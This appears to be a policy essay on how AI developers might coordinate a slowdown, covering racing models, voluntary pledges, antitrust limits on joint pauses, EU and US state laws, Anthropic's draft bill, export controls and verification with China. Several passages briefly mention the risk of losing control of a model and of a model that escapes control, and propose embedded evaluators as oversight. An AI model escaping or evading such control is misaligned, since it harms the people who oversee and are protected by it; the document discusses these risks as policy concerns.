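Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and greater enmity generally increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that information about the teams' abilities can increase it too. Suppose differences in ability can be as large as the lead a team would lose by taking full precautions, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If two teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If they know both teams' abilities, the risk averages 67 per cent, because a close race encourages the leader to take very few precautions. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing how capable each company's models are. It doesn't apply in the same way to publishing safeguards, which could help companies check each other's promises.

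The model has only one winner, whereas AI companies have so far sold competing products and repeatedly overtaken each other. The teams in the model also don't learn from each other. If Chinese developers' progress depends partly on American AI models, a leader that slows down would be harder to overtake than the table suggests.

### Pledges among developers who copy success

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and colleagues, 2022) models a population of developers that tend to copy the most successful strategy. Careless developers work faster than careful ones but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Developers can sign a pledge to be careful or decline. Other signatories or an institution punish those that break the pledge, but not those that never signed.

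Suppose a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, has a 50 per cent chance of a disaster, and competes with one rival for a large prize, valued at 1. The table shows each developer's average gain, adjusted for the time the race takes.

| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careless developer | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The two developers do better if both are careful than if both are careless, but each gains by being careless whatever the other does. With this difference in speed, carelessness tends to spread when the risk of disaster is below 78 per cent. Yet developers would be better off all being careful whenever the risk is above 33 per cent. Below 33 per cent, speed is worth the risk to developers, so punishing every careless one would make developers worse off.

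Han and colleagues found that voluntary pledges with sanctions can produce good results both when caution is worthwhile and when it isn't, because developers can sign in the first case and stay out in the second. A signatory might want a competitor clause because a developer that remains careful against a careless outsider gets nothing, whereas one that is careful only with other signatories gets 0.5 from them and 0.375 from outsiders. With the clause, signing is never worse than staying out.

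In practice, an AI company can't easily be careful towards one rival and careless towards another, because it sells the same product in competition with both. The joint AI pledges also lack the sanctions that the result depends on. In the theoretical model, a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it. A pandemic would hurt others too, so a risk worth taking for the developer may be far too high for everyone else. The finding that some careless developers should go unpunished therefore doesn't carry over to such harms.

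### Widespread harms and harms from one model

An agreement that covers most of the market can still do a lot of good when harm grows with use, as it does with bad medical advice from chatbots. If signatories serve 90 per cent of users and their safeguards prevent 80 per cent of the harm, total harm falls by 72 per cent. If the cost of the safeguards drives customers away and the signatories' share drops to 80 per cent, total harm still falls by 64 per cent.

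Misuse by a skilled attacker is closer to a weakest-link harm, because the attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model. An open-weight model is especially useful because the attacker can run it privately and remove its safeguards. How much an agreement limits this harm therefore depends mostly on how long outsiders take to release a model with the dangerous ability.

Outsiders may not take long to match a restricted model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, scored 84.5 per cent on a test of that skill, compared with 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos was well ahead on other measures, according to Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*. If open models match restricted ones after about six months, restrictions give defenders roughly that long to prepare. That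 may be enough time to repair the most important software, but it's probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against an engineered virus.

The risk of losing control of a model during development depends on what the model can do rather than how many people use it. An outsider can't lose control of a system it doesn't yet know how to build, so the leaders' restraint can delay this danger even if no outsider agrees to slow down. The delay lasts until the first outsider can build such a system, and it will be longer if outsiders depend on the leaders for much of their progress.

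## Ways to bind AI developers who have not signed

If the leading AI companies hold back, they can delay a dangerous system only until an outsider builds it. Several proposals therefore try to bind outsiders through agreements, rewards for signing, laws or control of the chips that AI needs. An agreement among developers is the least coercive option, but it may be illegal in the United States.

### A joint pause and antitrust law

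Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning that they won't consider any justification. These include agreements to restrict output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

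The risk depends on how developers design the pause. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers would then stop work on similar models, and all of them would resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead (2025) assessed four versions of this scheme in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

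| Version | What each developer commits to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing, though the public may press it to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with the same auditor, and a pause whenever its own or another developer's model fails | Considerable, but easier to defend |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers to commission tests, report failures and pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
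| Legal requirement | Obeying the law | None |

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, checks and penalties make a pause more effective but also help prove that an illegal agreement exists. A vague promise is therefore legally safer than one that rivals can rely on.

Developers might argue that safety justifies the agreement, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

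Some antitrust lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because most of the people at risk are not the AI companies' customers. These arguments are reasonable, but no company can count on them until a court accepts them.

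Developers can reduce the risk by cooperating on something other than speed. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The research plan is much easier to defend, but it leaves every company free to overtake the others, which is the problem a joint pause is supposed to solve.

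### The lawsuit and the proposed exemptions

Amodei's September essay said that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver, and the first lawsuit came within a week. Two days after the essay, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

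On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no leaked documents. The complaint cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. It doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake.

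The consumers want treble damages, three times the loss they can prove. If ten million subscribers had each lost $5 a month for six months because products improved more slowly, the loss would be $300 million and the damages $900 million. The companies may well win, since executives who publicly favour a slowdown haven't necessarily agreed to one. But the case gives their lawyers a reason to discourage any clearer commitment to slow down.

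Congress could remove much of this antitrust risk. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already keeps joint research from being treated as automatically illegal and can limit damages to the actual loss. It would probably cover joint testing but not a joint pause, because it doesn't protect agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests adding a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. A 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks could be a template for a similar law on dangerous AI models.

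AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators had secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Most antitrust specialists surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought that guidance from the authorities would help.

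The Justice Department could review a particular proposal and say whether it would be likely to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Consumers and state attorneys general could still sue, and a later administration could reverse the department's position.

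Even a complete exemption would protect only the companies that chose to join. It would not stop other developers from continuing their work, and by making a longer pause possible, it could increase what they gain by continuing.

### Europe's reward for signing

The European Union combines a voluntary code with a law that binds AI developers whether or not they sign the code. Its AI Act has regulated general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, since August 2025. Every developer that sells such a model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-weight models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

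The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how to meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code gives a developer a clearer way to show that it is obeying the law. A developer that refuses has to show this by other means and can expect more questions from the Commission.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

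This club benefit differs from a trusted label. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, offered members fewer planned inspections, but outsiders could legally ignore its rules. The AI Act applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the code, so its refusal matters much less than it would under a purely voluntary scheme.

The Commission could not fine developers of these models until 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to test the system. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. That is probably enough to influence a company with a large European business, but a foreign developer without staff or assets in Europe may not take it seriously.

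A developer can also avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe. Meta withheld an advanced open-weight model from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. Europeans then lose access to the model, but the developer can still release it elsewhere. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, keeping it out of Europe would do little to protect Europeans.

### American state laws and the federal government

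California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and report on their assessments of catastrophic risk. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report incidents.

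Both laws apply to companies that never signed a pledge. They also require developers to publish a safety framework, which several Seoul signatories had failed to do on time. But each developer still writes its own framework, and neither law lets the state block a dangerous model. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and might be less than the company would lose from bad publicity.

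Amodei supported both laws, as well as one in Illinois. He explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure made sense when nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. By mid-2026 he thought AI needed regulation closer to that of aircraft, with compulsory testing and government power to keep unsafe models off the market.

The federal government was moving in this direction without a new law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. Developers have a strong reason to cooperate with a nominally voluntary framework when the government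 can make them withdraw their models at short notice.

This approach can move faster than Congress, but officials have not published clear standards for it. As a result, a developer can't easily know what it has to do, and the public can't tell whether the government treats all developers alike. The approach also works best against American companies, which depend on American officials in many other ways.

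### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's five principles

Anthropic began circulating a draft federal bill in the autumn. It would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and let outside evaluators review them. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model.

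According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government stop a model only if it showed that the model was likely to soon cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before the House.

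Amodei's essay of 30 November went further. It proposed five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes in some detail:

- Developers would assess the risks of an advanced model before they trained it or used it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it considered unsafe.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
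- Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before they could make their models more capable.

The evaluators would make the other rules easier to check. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Six METR researchers have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

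The waiting period would be the biggest change. Amodei suggested starting with 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to wait only 14 days. If a company built a much more capable model every six months and waited 75 days each time, it would spend about 41 per cent of the year without its best model's help on capabilities research. Its progress would slow by less than that because it could still use older models.

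OpenAI has put more emphasis on standards that developers work out together. Companies can start on these without waiting for Congress, and the September accord commits its six signatories to meet regularly to work on them. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its safeguards into law. Until then, a company can avoid the shared standards by staying away from the meetings.

A law covering all American developers would bind those that have not signed, but its prospects are uncertain. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a duty to take reasonable precautions, government audits and a role for the courts in blocking models. President Trump suggested that existing powers were enough, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, as Stanton (2026)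 notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but they would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

Other critics think Amodei's principles are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would be simpler than a waiting period, but lawmakers would still have to define what it covers, and it would give foreign developers even more opportunity to get ahead.

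### Would the rules shut out smaller rivals?

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly that wanted an antitrust exemption as a pretext for forming a cartel. According to Axios, he also called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were using regulation for their own benefit. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, similarly said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."

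Testing, audits and security cost roughly the same however many customers a developer has. If they cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. The large company might therefore gain more from its smaller rival's extra costs than it loses by paying its own.

Rules about misuse could also be hardest on open-weight developers, which charge little or nothing for their models and can't withdraw them after release. These developers are among the main competitors of companies that sell access to closed models. The largest companies know the most about testing, so they would probably strongly influence the standards everyone else had to meet.

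Exempting small firms would address much of this concern. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework, which its draft bill follows, would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A company with $100 million in annual revenue would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

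But an exemption for small firms could also cover a developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distilling a larger one. For a weakest-link harm, that model could matter as much as one from Anthropic or Google. A better rule might exempt small developers from most paperwork but still require a basic test of any model that appears to have a dangerous ability. The government could pay for the test, much as a shared service could help small DNA suppliers screen their orders.

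The waiting period would apply to models that are much more capable than earlier ones, so it would mostly slow the leaders and give followers time to catch up. Anthropic would be one of the first companies it delayed. These effects make the waiting period hard to explain as an attempt to keep rivals out.

The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing against an antitrust exemption, which would let the largest companies discuss release dates and research plans without necessarily binding anyone else. If Congress required the same pause by law, the companies wouldn't need an exemption for it. Ferguson doesn't oppose all cooperation between competitors. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that he voted in 2024 against withdrawing the government's guidelines on it.

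Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, raises a different objection: developers already have a strong incentive to make their models safe, because nobody will buy a dangerous product. This is true of a model that deletes its user's files, but much less true of one that helps a customer attack somebody else, since the customer may be buying it for that purpose.

### Foreign developers and the supply of chips

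The other main objection to a national law is that it slows only the companies it covers. Opponents of the Factory Acts made a similar complaint about foreign manufacturers, but it has more force for AI because customers can switch to a Chinese model in minutes and an open-weight model can cross a border without passing through customs. If American developers wait 90 days and Chinese ones don't, the law could move the most advanced AI to a country where American regulators have no power.

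An American law could still cover foreign developers that sell in the United States. It could also bar American cloud companies from hosting models that have not passed the required tests. Businesses that want a legal and reliable service would mostly comply, but foreign governments and criminals who download the model and run it on their own computers would not.

Export controls restrict a developer's supplies instead of its access to customers. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These rules apply to developers that have signed nothing, but they cost American chip makers sales and give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. The controls originally covered only chips that crossed a border, so Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad, though the United States made this harder in 2026.

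By the Institute for Progress's figures, halving Chinese developers' computing power would add about 3.25 months to the American lead, or half that if distillation kept closing half the gap. A gain of 3.25 months could allow one 90-day waiting period. The cut in computing power would not make Chinese developers more careful or affect models they had already released.

### A verified agreement with China

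Only an agreement between the US and China could slow the leading developers in both countries. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter appeals to governments because a company can slow its own research but can't inspect a data centre in another country.

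Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. These aims may conflict, because Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a slowdown was meant to preserve the American lead, especially if the United States kept restricting China's access to chips throughout. But relaxing the controls would be a valuable concession, and the United States would have less to bargain with if it had already made it.

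Verification would probably start with chips, because training an advanced model takes many of them and a lot of electricity. Suppose a banned training run needs 100,000 chips for three months. A secret site with 10,000 chips would need 30 months, so inspectors who missed it at first would still have time to find it.

This protection weakens as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to train the same model falls by two-thirds each year, a secret run that would take 30 months if started today would take ten if started a year later, and just over three if started a year after that. An agreement based on counting chips would therefore have to lower its limits regularly, or it would soon allow the training runs it was meant to prevent.

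The US and Chinese governments have made a small start. In September, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the announcement. A hotline can help one government warn the other about an accident, but neither can use it to check whether the other has slowed down.
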